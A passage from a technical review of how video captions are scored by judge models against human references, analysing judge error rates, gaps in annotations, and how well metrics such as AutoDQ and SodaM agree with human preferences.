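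Another option is to put the relation into the event, as in "He takes out the ring before he kneels". *AVSCap* does this for simultaneous sights and sounds. Its judge accepts a caption in which a car hits a wall "with a loud crash" but rejects one in which the sound comes later.

### What judge errors do to a score

Let *p* be the true support rate, the share of events that the other text really supports. The judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of supported events that it accepts, and its specificity *f* is the share of unsupported events that it rejects. It therefore accepts *ps* of all events correctly and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) by mistake:

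measured rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − f)

If a judge has a sensitivity (*s*) of 0.85 and a specificity (*f*) of 0.90, a caption with a true rate of 60% has a measured rate of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.55, or 55%. A caption with a true rate of 50% has a measured rate of 47.5%. The gap between the two captions shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* + *f* − 1, which is 0.75 here.

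This judge's errors raise the measured rate when the true rate is below 40% and lower it when the true rate is above 40%. Below 40%, false acceptances outnumber false rejections.

These calculations assume that the judge is equally accurate for every captioning model. If one model's wording differs more from the reference, the judge may miss more of its correct events. Suppose one model has a true rate of 55%, but its unusual wording lowers the judge's sensitivity to 0.75. Its measured rate is then 45.8%, below the 47.5% measured for the model with a true rate of 50%.

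Training on text in the style of the references could create such an advantage. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2 on their own annotations, its AutoDQ score rose from 0.344 to 0.422. Much of the gain may come from better descriptions of faces, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of wording closer to that of the references. But they did find that differences in format biased ChatGPT's 1-to-5 ratings, so they had ChatGPT rewrite each caption in the reference's format before rating it.

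### How often judges agree with people

*AVSCap* reports the test closest to AutoDQ's recall. On 200 videos, people and three judge models decided whether captions covered individual events from human-written descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 94% of decisions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 90% and Qwen3.5-27B on 88%. Agreement was 92% to 97% for visual events but only 84% to 91% for events that linked a sight to a sound, which suggests that relations between events are harder to judge.

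Plain agreement can look high when most verdicts are the same. If a caption covers 15% of the events, a judge that rejects every event will agree with people 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

*When Seeing Is Not Believing* compares language-model judges with the human majority on 182 annotated points in 50 videos. On answers from GPT-5.5, the judges agreed with the human majority 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.886. They wrongly accepted four points and wrongly rejected six. On answers from Qwen-3.5-Plus, agreement was 90.7% and kappa 0.811, with eight wrong acceptances and nine wrong rejections. Because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, the judges accepted only two fewer points than the human majority for GPT-5.5 and one fewer for Qwen. With so few points, the lower agreement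 on Qwen's answers could be due to chance.

Short answers are easier for a judge model to assess. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of how well models notice brief events, a judge agreed with each of three annotators on 96.7% to 97.5% of 764 open answers (kappa 0.870 to 0.898). The annotators saw only the model's answer and the reference answer, so they had the same evidence as a text-only judge.

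Some matches are difficult for people too. On the 347 differences in *Video Action Differencing*, annotators agreed with one another 75.7% of the time on average. The paper reports that the language model agreed with them 73.9% of the time on average, although the three rates in its table average 72.2%. Either way, a stronger judge could not agree much more with all three annotators, because they disagree among themselves.

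*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports a similar limit for a judge model that checked whether summaries of several videos covered individual sentences. On 240 items, the scores of pairs of annotators correlated at 0.72 to 0.78, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.71 with the annotators' average. An average is usually less noisy than one person's scores, so the gap between the judge and the annotators was probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

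These results show that current models can match events well, but they don't provide a sensitivity or specificity for the GPT-3.5 judge that Wang and colleagues used.

### Changing the judge

Two judges with different error rates can give the same captions different scores. The judge in the earlier example measured a true support rate of 50% as 47.5%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would measure it as 55%, the score that the first judge gave to captions with a true rate of 60%. Someone comparing scores from the two judges could wrongly conclude that one captioning model is better than another.

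*AVSCap* provides a real example. Three judges scored the same captions from three models on 200 videos, with these overall recall scores in per cent:

| Captioning model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video-7B | 14.57 | 15.02 | 15.63 |
| HumanOmniV2-7B | 13.92 | 14.50 | 15.13 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6-8B | 13.53 | 14.15 | 14.78 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. But the weakest model scored 14.78 with Qwen as the judge, more than the 14.57 the strongest scored with DeepSeek. Changing the judge moved every model's score by more than a point, while the gap between the strongest and weakest models was never much more than a point under any one judge.

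The type of judgement affects how much the choice of judge matters. *OmniCapBench* scored identical outputs with Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores were 71.2, 83.1 and 93.9 when the judges rated whole captions, but 56.8, 58.2 and 57.6 when they compared individual descriptions that the benchmark had already aligned. AutoDQ's decisions are narrower than a whole-caption rating, but its judge still has to find the relevant part of the text, so how much its scores depend on the judge may fall between the two.

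Even a yes-or-no decision about one verb can depend on the judge. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged whether verbs described 100 images. Compared with human judgments, both tended to overestimate how often the verbs were correct, and the two models' results differed. These models saw the images, so their errors may come from perception as well as language.

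None of these tests changed AutoDQ's judge while keeping its captions and event lists fixed, and a limited search found no other study that did. But studies use different judges, and *VideoCap-R1*, for example, uses Qwen2.5-72B. If a study also changes the model that extracts events, a different score could come from the event lists, the verdicts or both.

If rescoring every caption with one judge isn't practical, an evaluator could have people label a sample of events, estimate *s* and *f*, and solve the formula for *p*:

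p = (measured rate + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

For the first judge, correcting a measured rate of 55% gives (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 60%, which is the true rate. The correction requires labelled examples from each captioning model, because a single sensitivity estimate for all models would leave in place any advantage a model gets from familiar wording.

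## What missing annotations and omitted events do to the scores

Correcting for the judge's mistakes gives the share of a caption's events that the reference supports. This share can still differ greatly from the share that happened in the video, because annotators leave events out. Even a perfect judge would reject Caption A's statement that the woman sets the bottle down, since the reference doesn't include it.

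### Why the worse caption wins

Suppose a caption contains *n* events. Of these, *t* happened in the video and *r* have support in the reference. If the judge makes no mistakes and the reference contains nothing false, every supported event also happened, so:

r / n = (t / n) × (r / t)

Measured precision therefore equals true precision multiplied by the recorded share, which is the share of the caption's true events that the annotator wrote down. For Caption A, 4/8 = 7/8 × 4/7. For Caption B, the recorded share is 4/4, so its measured precision equals its true precision of 4/5. In per cent:

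| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| Recorded share | 57.1 | 100.0 |
| Measured precision | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Measured recall | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| **AutoDQ's F1** | **57.1** | **72.7** |
| **F1 against the video** | **77.8** | **53.3** |

AutoDQ puts B, the worse caption, more than 15 points ahead.

The recorded share depends on the caption as well as the annotator. The annotator recorded six of the clip's ten events, including every true event in caption B but only four of the seven in caption A. Detailed captions will usually have a lower recorded share because they include more events that some annotators would leave out.

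Differences in the recorded share can therefore reverse the ranking of two models. A model with a true precision of 80% and a recorded share of 50% gets a measured precision of 40%, while a model with a true precision of 70% and a recorded share of 60% gets 42%.

The same arithmetic shows when reporting another true event stops raising the expected score. If each of the *r* supported events in a caption of *n* events corresponds to exactly one of the *g* reference events, F1 is 2r / (n + g). Adding an event raises the expected F1 only if the probability that the reference supports it exceeds r / (n + g), which is half the current F1. For Caption B the threshold is 36.4%, so adding an event that the annotator had a one-in-three chance of recording would lower the expected score even if the event certainly happened. At an F1 of 40%, which is closer to real results on DREAM-1K, the threshold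 is 20%. The penalty for detail is therefore milder for today's models than for Caption B, but the chance that an annotator records a cat sniffing a glass may well be below 20%.

Because AutoDQ ignores static detail, only missing actions, motions and changes lower the score.

### What recall cannot detect

Missing annotations affect recall less obviously. Both captions have a measured recall of 66.7%, but B's true recall is 40%, because the annotator also missed most of the events that B omits.

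Some omissions don't affect the scores at all. The woman closes the window, but neither the annotator nor either caption mentions it. If she had left the window alone, every AutoDQ score would be the same, but A's true recall would be 7/9 instead of 7/10. Both people and models can easily miss quick movements and background movements, so these errors are unlikely to be random.

Recall also gives every reference event the same weight. A caption that leaves out the woman switching on the light and laughing covers four of the six reference events, and so does one that leaves out the pouring and the cat's jump, although a reader of the second caption would miss most of what happens. The importance weights that Hu and colleagues collected would give these two captions different scores, but no weighting can account for an event missing from the reference annotations.

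### Correct gestures scored as hallucinations

A real example of an annotation gap comes from a related task, describing one marked object or person in an image or video. *Describe Anything* (Lian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model for this task and tested it on VideoRefer-Bench, where GPT-4o compares each description with a reference caption and rates it from 1 to 5 on four aspects, including hallucination.

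In one clip, a man stands as if reporting the news. The reference mentions his short black hair, his black jacket and his position on the left. The model's description adds that he clasps his hands, raises them slightly and opens them outward as he talks. GPT-4o gave it 1 for hallucination and explained that the gestures and expressions were not in the reference. Lian and colleagues checked the video and found the gestures and expressions correct. The description also gives the man a denim shirt instead of a black jacket, which could also have affected the score, but GPT-4o's explanation doesn't mention the clothing.

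Their results on the whole benchmark show the same pattern. Among models without training on similar data, Elysium-7B had the best hallucination score, at 3.59. But it scored only 0.30 for describing appearance and 0.02 for describing change over time, so it must have described almost nothing. Lian and colleagues' model scored 2.58 for hallucination, with 3.30 and 3.03 on the other two aspects. When they added training data from the same source as the benchmark, its hallucination score rose to 3.09. The model may have invented less, or learned which details the reference captions usually include. In the second case, the share of its details that appear in the reference captions would rise without any gain in accuracy.

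This is evidence that gaps in the reference annotations can ruin individual scores, but Lian and colleagues analyse only one example and don't report how often this happens. A 1-to-5 rating also works differently from event precision, which would count each unlisted gesture in the caption as a separate error.

### ARGUS separates omission from hallucination

*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of failure and also checks how often gaps in the reference cause false alarms. Its benchmark has 500 videos averaging 26.3 seconds. GPT-4o compares each sentence of a caption with the reference and labels it as entailed, contradicted or undetermined. It also classifies the sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action, and identifies the reference sentence that supports it.

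The hallucination cost adds 1 for each sentence that the reference doesn't entail. It also adds 0.1 for each pair of correct actions in the wrong order. An algorithm chooses the alignment between the two texts that gives the lowest total, which is then divided by the highest possible total:

(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1) / 2

where *n* is the number of sentences in the caption and *d* the number of entailed action sentences. The omission cost reverses the roles of the two texts, so the judge checks each reference sentence against the caption. Lower is better for both.

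The cost is higher than the share of unsupported sentences because correct actions mostly drop out of the denominator. For example, a caption with ten sentences, of which four are unsupported and three are correct actions in the right order, has a cost of 4 / 7.3, or 54.8%, rather than 40%. Swapping two of the actions would raise it only to 56.2%. In practice, ordering mistakes made up at most about 4% of any model's total.

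Of the 23 models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both had about 44%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro had 48%. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost. All of these models have since been superseded, but the benchmark is still in use.

An experiment in *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) shows why it helps to report both costs. The paper tests ways of saving compute by discarding most of a model's visual input. The full model had a hallucination cost of 55.08 and an omission cost of 73.30. With one method that kept only 10% of the input, the hallucination cost fell to 51.54, but the omission cost rose to 79.01. The pruned model would look better than the full one if only the hallucination cost were reported.

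Scoring hallucinations and omissions separately doesn't solve the problem of gaps in the reference, since a true statement missing from it still counts as a hallucination. About two-thirds of the errors in *ARGUS* were undetermined and one-third were contradictions, and the undetermined share grew as models improved. Rawal and colleagues conclude that models invent content more often than they contradict the video. But a true detail missing from the reference would also be labeled undetermined, and better models probably report more such details.

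Their study of human reviewers helps to separate the explanations. Twenty-six graduate students watched clips and reviewed the judge's verdict on each sentence. They agreed with 91.26% of verdicts on average. The disagreements, as a share of all sentences, were:

| Type of sentence | Judge said hallucination, reviewers disagreed (%) | Judge said entailed, reviewers disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.1 | 0.0 |
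| Visual description | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Action | 1.3 | 0.0 |

False alarms were ten times as common as missed hallucinations, and most concerned visual details such as background objects. False alarms affected 8% of sentences, far fewer than the judge normally flags, so gaps in the annotations probably explain only a minority of the undetermined verdicts. However, the reviewers saw each verdict before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

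The low figure for actions is encouraging for AutoDQ, which counts only events, but we can't assume it applies to DREAM-1K. The references in *ARGUS* average 477 words, or about 18 words per second of video (average length divided by average duration), compared with about seven for DREAM-1K. Shorter references probably leave out more actions. *Beneath the Scores* (2026), a study of how benchmarks measure hallucination, makes the general point that *ARGUS* gives a useful signal but on a separate dataset.

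Changing the judge model would not reveal gaps in the reference annotations. Four other judges ranked the captioning models much as GPT-4o did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, but all five used the same references.

Some of those references may also omit the same events that models miss. Most came from VDC, where GPT-4o wrote the first drafts and people corrected them. If GPT-4o missed an event and the human editor didn't add it, a captioning model that misses the same event isn't penalized.

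### DREAM-1K scores in 2026

Gao and colleagues report DREAM-1K scores for several more recent general models, in per cent:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 42.67 | 39.26 | 40.89 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.97 | 50.80 | 39.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 33.35 | 38.32 | 35.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 29.48 | 40.77 | 34.22 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 39.07 | 28.17 | 32.74 |
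| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.72 | 28.90 | 31.54 |

Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, covers half of the reference events, far more than any other model in the table, but the references support only a third of the events in its captions. Qwen3-VL-235B has higher recall than the 30B version but lower precision and a lower F1.

A rough calculation suggests what lies behind these figures. DREAM-1K has 6.3 reference events per clip on average. If supported events in the caption and the reference correspond one to one, Seed covers about 3.2 of them, and a precision of 33% implies about 9.7 events per caption. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 2.5 covered events and 5.8 events per caption. Seed therefore reports about four more events per clip, of which fewer than one has support in the reference. (It would also mean that many of Seed's captions reach the extraction prompt's limit of ten events, so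 some of their content may not count towards precision at all.)

Whether Seed or Gemini wrote the better captions depends on whether the other three or so events happened. If they did, Seed's captions are much more complete and about as accurate, but if Seed invented them, Gemini's are clearly better. The F1 scores are less than a point apart and fit both possibilities. By the formula, Seed's precision of 33% could mean a true precision of 90% and a recorded share of 37%, or a true precision of 40% and a recorded share of 82%.

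A smaller Qwen3-VL model reached 89.4% precision against Yang and colleagues' denser references. This is one hint that gaps in the references account for a good part of the low precision, although Yang and colleagues' looser matching rules may explain some of the difference. The outside review of DREAM-1K's human references gives no error rate.

An audit could separate the rejected events into hallucinations, annotation gaps and judge errors. An evaluator would pick 300 clips at random, draw one rejected event from each, and ask two people to watch the footage without knowing the judge's verdict and decide whether the event happened. If it did, they would read the reference and decide whether it omits the event or describes it in words that the judge failed to recognise.

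If 60% of Seed's rejected events turned out to be true, its actual precision would be about 33% + 0.6 × 67%, or 73%, with a sampling margin of roughly four points either way. This assumes the accepted events are correct, which a second, smaller sample could check. The evaluator would have to repeat the audit for each model, because the share measured on Seed's long captions wouldn't apply to Gemini's shorter ones.

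### Charge it, discount it or ignore it

Without such an audit, a scoring method needs a rule for caption events that match nothing in the reference. AutoDQ and video-SALMONN 2 give them the full penalty, while CuRe gives half credit to those that its verifier accepts.

A third rule is to ignore unmatched events unless they are false. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, use it to train a model that describes the actions of robots and people. FLORA is a set of NVIDIA models for labelling robotics data. Its captioning model describes one short interval at a time, and its reward is:

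2M / (R + M + F)

The reference consists of requirements, such as the correct action or object, each with a fixed weight. *R* is the total weight of the requirements that the source video supports, *M* is the weight of those that the caption covers, and *F* is the penalty for demonstrated factual errors. An assertion that the judge cannot verify doesn't count as a demonstrated error.

The formula is an F1 score, except that its precision ignores true events outside the reference. Precision is M / (M + F) and recall is M / R, so their harmonic mean is 2M / (R + M + F).

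With a weight of 1 for every event and error, both kitchen captions have R = 6 and M = 4. Each also falsely reports that the woman drinks the milk, so F = 1 and both score 8/11, or 72.7%. The table compares the three rules with a score that counts all true events. The scales differ, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Treatment of true events outside the reference | Caption A | Caption B |
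|---|---|---|
| Charged in full (AutoDQ) | 57.1 | 72.7 |
| Half credit (CuRe's calibrated score) | 69.6 | 76.0 |
| Ignored (FLORA's formula, equal weights) | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Full credit (F1 against the video) | 77.8 | 53.3 |

A tie is better than ranking B first, but it still gives A no credit for being more complete. Training a model on this score doesn't reward it for omitting true events or for adding true events that the reference lacks.

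FLORA's actual weights are 0.50 for actions, 0.25 for the identity of objects, 0.20 for coordination between hands or grippers, and 0.05 for other details, so a wrong action lowers the score far more than a wrong detail. Leng and colleagues also multiply every error by 1.25. Applying only this multiplier to the kitchen captions would lower both scores to 71.1%.

FLORA penalizes a false claim only once, even if the caption repeats it, so splitting a hallucination into more pieces doesn't increase the penalty. It also leaves out requirements that the video doesn't clearly support, so some of the annotators' mistakes don't lower a caption's score.

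Ignoring unmatched events leaves undetected hallucinations unpenalized. If the judge failed to notice that the woman never drinks the milk, *F* would be 0 and both captions would rise to 80%. AutoDQ instead rejects the drinking by default, without checking the video. The reliability of FLORA's rule therefore depends on how accurately its judge detects hallucinations. In Leng and colleagues' benchmark, the judge is GPT-6 Astra, which receives sampled frames along with the requirements. They acknowledge that it may favour its own captions, since it is also one of the models tested.

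The rule also doesn't penalize padding. This matters little when a caption is a single instruction for a few seconds of video, such as picking up red flowers with the left hand. But a model that describes whole clips could add trivial true statements or unverifiable claims without lowering its score, so the rule would need a length limit there. Leng and colleagues compare complete systems with different inputs, so their results don't show how much this treatment of unmatched content contributes.

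### More than one annotator

These rules all try to make up for an incomplete reference. Another approach is to make the reference more complete by asking several people to describe each clip, as the Pyramid method does for summaries.

Suppose a second annotator watches the kitchen clip and also writes down six events. Four match the first annotator's: the woman entering, taking the milk and pouring it, and the cat jumping. The other two are the woman setting down the bottle and stroking the cat. A caption event now counts as supported if either description supports it. For recall, each event is weighted by the number of annotators who recorded it, so the weights sum to 12.

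| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6/8 = 75.0% | 4/5 = 80.0% |
| Weighted recall | 10/12 = 83.3% | 8/12 = 66.7% |
| **F1** | **78.9%** | **72.7%** |

One extra description is enough to rank the better caption first. The weights also reduce the penalty for leaving out the light switch, which only one annotator mentioned.

If each person independently had a 57% chance of recording any true event in Caption A, two people would together record 82% of the events and three would record 92%. Real annotators would probably help less than this, because people tend to mention the same things. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance of recording four of the seven events and a 13% chance of recording the other three. One person would still record 57% on average, but two would reach only 67% and three only 72%. Nenkova and Passonneau found a somewhat similar pattern in summaries,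 where new content still appeared after the fourth writer.

Extra references seem to bring scores closer to human ratings, but going from one reference to nine raised G-VEval's correlation with those ratings only slightly. Adding annotators also adds mistakes. If one annotator wrongly writes that the woman drinks the milk, that reference supports every caption with the same error.

A second description is useful even if an evaluator can afford it for only a few hundred clips, because the overlap between the two descriptions gives an estimate of how many events both annotators missed. In the kitchen clip, the first annotator recorded six events, including four of the six that the second recorded. If the two chose independently, the first recorded about two-thirds of all the events, which implies a total of 6 ÷ (4/6) = 9. The clip actually contains ten. The estimate will usually be too low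 because annotators often overlook the same events.

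## Do event scores agree with human judgement?

An event score can be useful if it ranks captions in the same order as people do, even if it is wrong about how much of each caption is true. A benchmark compares models, so its scores only need to agree with people on average over many clips, but a training reward compares captions of the same video, so it needs to agree with people on each pair.

Scores identify the better of two models much less reliably on a single clip than on an average over many clips. Suppose one model writes better captions than another and scores 2 points higher on average, but the gap on a single clip varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the better model scores higher on only 54% of clips. Averaged over 1,000 clips, it scores higher 99.9% of the time. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour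 one model.

### Blind comparisons of the Tarsier models

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking of models on 300 randomly chosen DREAM-1K clips. Annotators saw two descriptions of each clip in random order, without the models' names, and chose the better one or marked them as equal. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar study of the final Tarsier2 model on 250 clips. In the table, the human margin is the share of clips the first model won minus the share it lost, in percentage points. The F1 scores come from the full set of 1,000 clips.

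| Comparison | Clips | AutoDQ F1 | F1 gap | Equal (%) | Human margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier-34B and PLLaVA-34B | 300 | 36.3, 28.2 | +8.1 | 8.0 | +51.4 |
| Tarsier2-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 250 | 42.0, 36.2 | +5.8 | 33.7 | +24.9 |
| Tarsier2-7B and GPT-4o | 250 | 42.0, 39.2 | +2.8 | 40 | +8.6 |
| Tarsier-34B and GPT-4V | 300 | 36.3, 34.4 | +1.9 | 12.3 | +12.3 |
| Tarsier2-7B (September 2024 version) and GPT-4o | 300 | 40.1, 39.2 | +0.9 | 58.4 | +4.8 |
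| Tarsier-34B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 300 | 36.3, 36.2 | +0.1 | 37.3 | −6.7 |

The margins for the final Tarsier2 come from the paper's results section and match its abstract, but the introduction gives +7.8 against GPT-4o and +12.3 against Gemini. Yuan and colleagues also compared Tarsier2 with Tarsier-34B, whose F1 is 5.7 points lower. Their sentence reporting the result contradicts itself, but Tarsier2 apparently won on 42.8% of clips and lost on 15.8%.

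AutoDQ's ranking differs from the annotators' only for Tarsier-34B and Gemini, whose F1 scores are 0.1 points apart. With 300 clips, the sampling error on the annotators' margin for Gemini is about nine points either way, so their preference may be due to chance. Both human margins against GPT-4o may also be due to chance. In every comparison where the annotators clearly preferred one model, AutoDQ ranks that model higher too, and larger F1 gaps mostly go with larger human margins.

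Recall alone would have matched human judgement slightly better than F1. In all six comparisons in the table, the model that people preferred had the higher recall, but it had the higher precision in only three. Missing annotations may distort precision more than recall, which would explain this pattern, but the annotators may also have cared more about completeness. The evidence is weak because the three comparisons where the other model had the higher precision are also the three that chance could explain.

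The instructions in Wang and colleagues' study made human judgements more likely to agree with AutoDQ. Annotators had to imagine reading the descriptions to a blind person and choose the more helpful one. They had to focus on actions, behaviour and changes, and give no extra credit for static details unless those details helped to explain a key event. AutoDQ ignores static details too. The results therefore show that AutoDQ measures roughly what its developers wanted to measure, but readers who also want to know what people and places look like might rank the models differently.

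These studies also leave out the hardest cases, where one model has much higher recall and the other much higher precision, as with Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Every comparison in them includes a Tarsier model.

### How the choice of models changes a correlation

With more models, researchers can calculate a correlation between scores and human ratings. *AuroraCap* (Chai, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for VDCscore, a fixed-question score for the VDC benchmark. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes questions and answers from the reference description, answers the same questions from the caption, and compares the two sets of answers. For the human ratings, people compared captions from different models, and Chai and colleagues converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

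VDCscore reportedly correlated better with human ratings of video models than did ROUGE, a word-overlap score, or grades from ChatGPT. Its correlation with those ratings, recalculated from the published results table, is about 0.83 across the 12 video models and about 0.57 when the table's four image models are included.

People gave three of those four image models the lowest ratings, but VDCscore ranked all four in the middle. LLaVA-1.6-13B came sixth of 16 on VDCscore and last in the human ratings. One likely reason is that many of the questions concern objects and backgrounds, which a model can describe without following any movement. A score that counts only events should be less affected by this, but Chai and colleagues didn't test one.

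The human ratings used in such a correlation can be very stable. *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment* (2017) had online workers rate captions from systems in a 2016 competition, then repeated the exercise. The two sets of average scores were almost perfectly correlated. The study also included captions written by people, which scored highest, at 88.2%.

### Ranking two captions of one video

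*TimeChat-Captioner* (2026) reports agreement with human judgement both for models and for individual captions. It introduces a model that divides a video into timed scenes and describes the events, background, sound, dialogue and camera work in each. The paper's score, SodaM, aligns these scenes with those in a human-written reference, and a judge model then assesses the text. The developers also use SodaM as a GRPO reward, so its accuracy on individual captions directly affects training.

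Three experts made 129 blind comparisons between captions from five models. Seven were ties, which left 122. The table shows how often each score was higher for the caption the expert preferred, and how well the models' average scores correlated with their Elo ratings. METEOR is another word-overlap score, and SODA_c is an older score for captions with timestamps.

| Score | Agreement on caption pairs (%) | Correlation across five models |
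|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 47.5 | 0.44 |
| METEOR | 55.7 | 0.17 |
| SODA_c | 60.7 | 0.55 |
| SodaM, judged by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5 | 0.93 |
| SodaM, judged by GPT-5.1 | 76.2 | 0.95 |
| SodaM, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9 | 0.96 |
| SodaM, judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.9 | 0.96 |

Random choice would give 50% agreement. SodaM is clearly better than that and than the older scores, but even with the best judges it gives the higher score to the caption the expert considered worse in more than one pair in five. The correlation of 0.96 is across models, so it doesn't show how often the score and the expert disagree on individual pairs.

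The correlation can also be high when the score ranks two models in the wrong order. With DeepSeek as the judge, SodaM gave Qwen2.5-Omni 23.8 and Qwen3-Omni 19.8, even though people preferred Qwen3-Omni in 75.0% of their comparisons and Qwen2.5-Omni in 16.7%. The correlation was still 0.93, because the other three models scored between 44.5 and 48.6. With only five models in two widely separated groups, a high correlation mostly shows that the score distinguishes the groups.

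Agreement on caption pairs may overstate how well a score works as a reward, because the two captions in each pair came from different models. In the Tarsier study, people preferred Tarsier-34B to PLLaVA-34B on 71.7% of clips and PLLaVA on 20.3%. A rule that always chose Tarsier's caption would agree with people on 78% of the pairs that weren't ties. A score can therefore reach SodaM's level of agreement just by always ranking the stronger model's caption higher. In GRPO, all the captions in a group come from the same model, so a score can't rank them this way.

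People's inconsistency limits how often any score can agree with them. Suppose two people choose the same caption in 80% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent and equally common, each picks the better caption in about 89% of pairs, so even a perfect score would agree with either person only that often. Under these assumptions, and with the same correction formula as for a judge's errors, SodaM's 77.9% agreement would mean that it picks the better caption in 86% of pairs. *TimeChat-Captioner* doesn't report how often its experts agreed with one another, so the real correction is unknown. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between their three annotators either, because each judged a different 100 pairs for each comparison.

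Other studies also find moderate agreement below the level of whole models. Roy Dipta and colleagues list a Kendall correlation of 48.1 for G-VEval with nine references. If we ignore ties, this means that G-VEval put about 74% of caption pairs in the same order as people did.

Oguz and colleagues report rank correlations between scores based on separate facts and people's judgements of factual correctness. For relations, the facts closest to events, the correlation was 0.37 when the score used the reference caption and 0.22 when it used the video. Both are lower than the correlations for single roles. People judged whether the stated facts were correct, so the study provides little evidence of how well the scores detect omissions.

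### Accepting and correcting captions

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators to correct captions instead of choosing between them. The study, CaptionBench, used 196 clips, most under 30 seconds, and six recent models. Each model wrote a one-paragraph overview of the clip and a separate timeline describing it window by window. Annotators judged 1,144 overviews, accepting 752 as written and rejecting 392.

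Khedia and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores could separate the accepted overviews from the rejected ones. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted overview scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. BLEU-4 reached 0.510, and a score similar to CIDEr reached 0.528. Preferring shorter overviews did about as well, at 0.524.

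BLEU-4 did no better than chance at telling apart the overviews that annotators accepted and rejected, yet it had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the share of overviews they accepted from each model. With only six models, a correlation that high can easily happen by chance (p = 0.24). A paper that reported only the correlation might make BLEU look like a fairly good measure of captions.

A model that watched the video did only slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the defects in 949 captions from five of the models, and its defect counts had an AUC of 0.558 (95% interval 0.519 to 0.597). The comparison puts Gemini at a slight disadvantage, because it counted defects in the timeline as well as the overview. But it also favoured its own captions, finding an average of 1.19 defects in them compared with 1.64 to 2.48 in those of the other models, even though people accepted fewer overviews from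 Gemini than from any other model except one. This adds to the evidence that a video verifier should not come from the same family as the captioning model.

Khedia and colleagues didn't test AutoDQ, so these results don't show how it would have done. Their standard would also be hard to match with an event score, because one material error is enough for a rejection, and 34.7% of the corrections changed fewer than six words. In an overview with eight events, one false event lowers precision by only 12.5 points. Differences in how much the annotators of two clips wrote down could easily have a larger effect.

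### Human verdicts also depend on the method

The annotators in CaptionBench used the same list of error types to judge each timeline and the overview. They recorded more errors of every type in the timelines.

| Type of error | Overview (% of captions) | Timeline (% of captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3 | 33.9 |
| Important omission | 11.5 | 17.9 |
| Camera or shot | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Unsupported inference | 2.4 | 4.9 |
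| Order or timing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Khedia and colleagues offer two explanations for the large difference in camera errors. The timeline had a separate field for the camera, so models had to make claims about it that they could leave out of the overview. Annotators may also overlook a mistake in a paragraph that otherwise reads well. Length is a third possible reason, since the timelines had a median of 224 words and the overviews 64 to 95, depending on the model. The study can't separate these effects.

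AutoDQ doesn't count camera movements, so the camera errors matter less here than the factual errors and omissions. If annotators overlook errors when they read a whole paragraph, some disagreements between event scores and human preferences will be the annotators' mistakes. Checking events one at a time could then find errors that an overall comparison misses.

The same human annotations can also rank models differently depending on whether people count all mistakes or only serious ones. Muse Spark 1.2 came second of the six models by the share of overviews accepted, at 72.1%, behind Qwen3.8-Max at 72.7%. But 16.3% of Muse Spark's captions had at least one timeline window that needed an almost complete rewrite, the highest share of any model, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3.8-Max.

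In CaptionBench, one annotator judged each caption and a reviewer then checked the judgement. The reviewer changed only 20 of 1,143 overall verdicts, but this doesn't show how often two people working independently would agree. All the authors work for Deccan AI. Entrepreneur India's *Deccan AI Bags USD 25 Mn in Series A Round* (2026) describes the company as a provider of training data and evaluation services, and Briter's *Deccan AI* lists pools of expert annotators among its products. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that automatic scores fail where human correction succeeds. That finding is in line with earlier research on word-overlap scores, so the commercial interest is more of a concern for the claims about the value of human correction.

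### Testing AutoDQ on single captions

Wang and colleagues don't report how often the caption their annotators preferred also had the higher AutoDQ F1, but they have most of the data needed to calculate this. Their four comparisons produced 1,200 verdicts, of which about 850 were not ties, and AutoDQ has already scored the same models on the same clips, so the calculation would require no new annotation.

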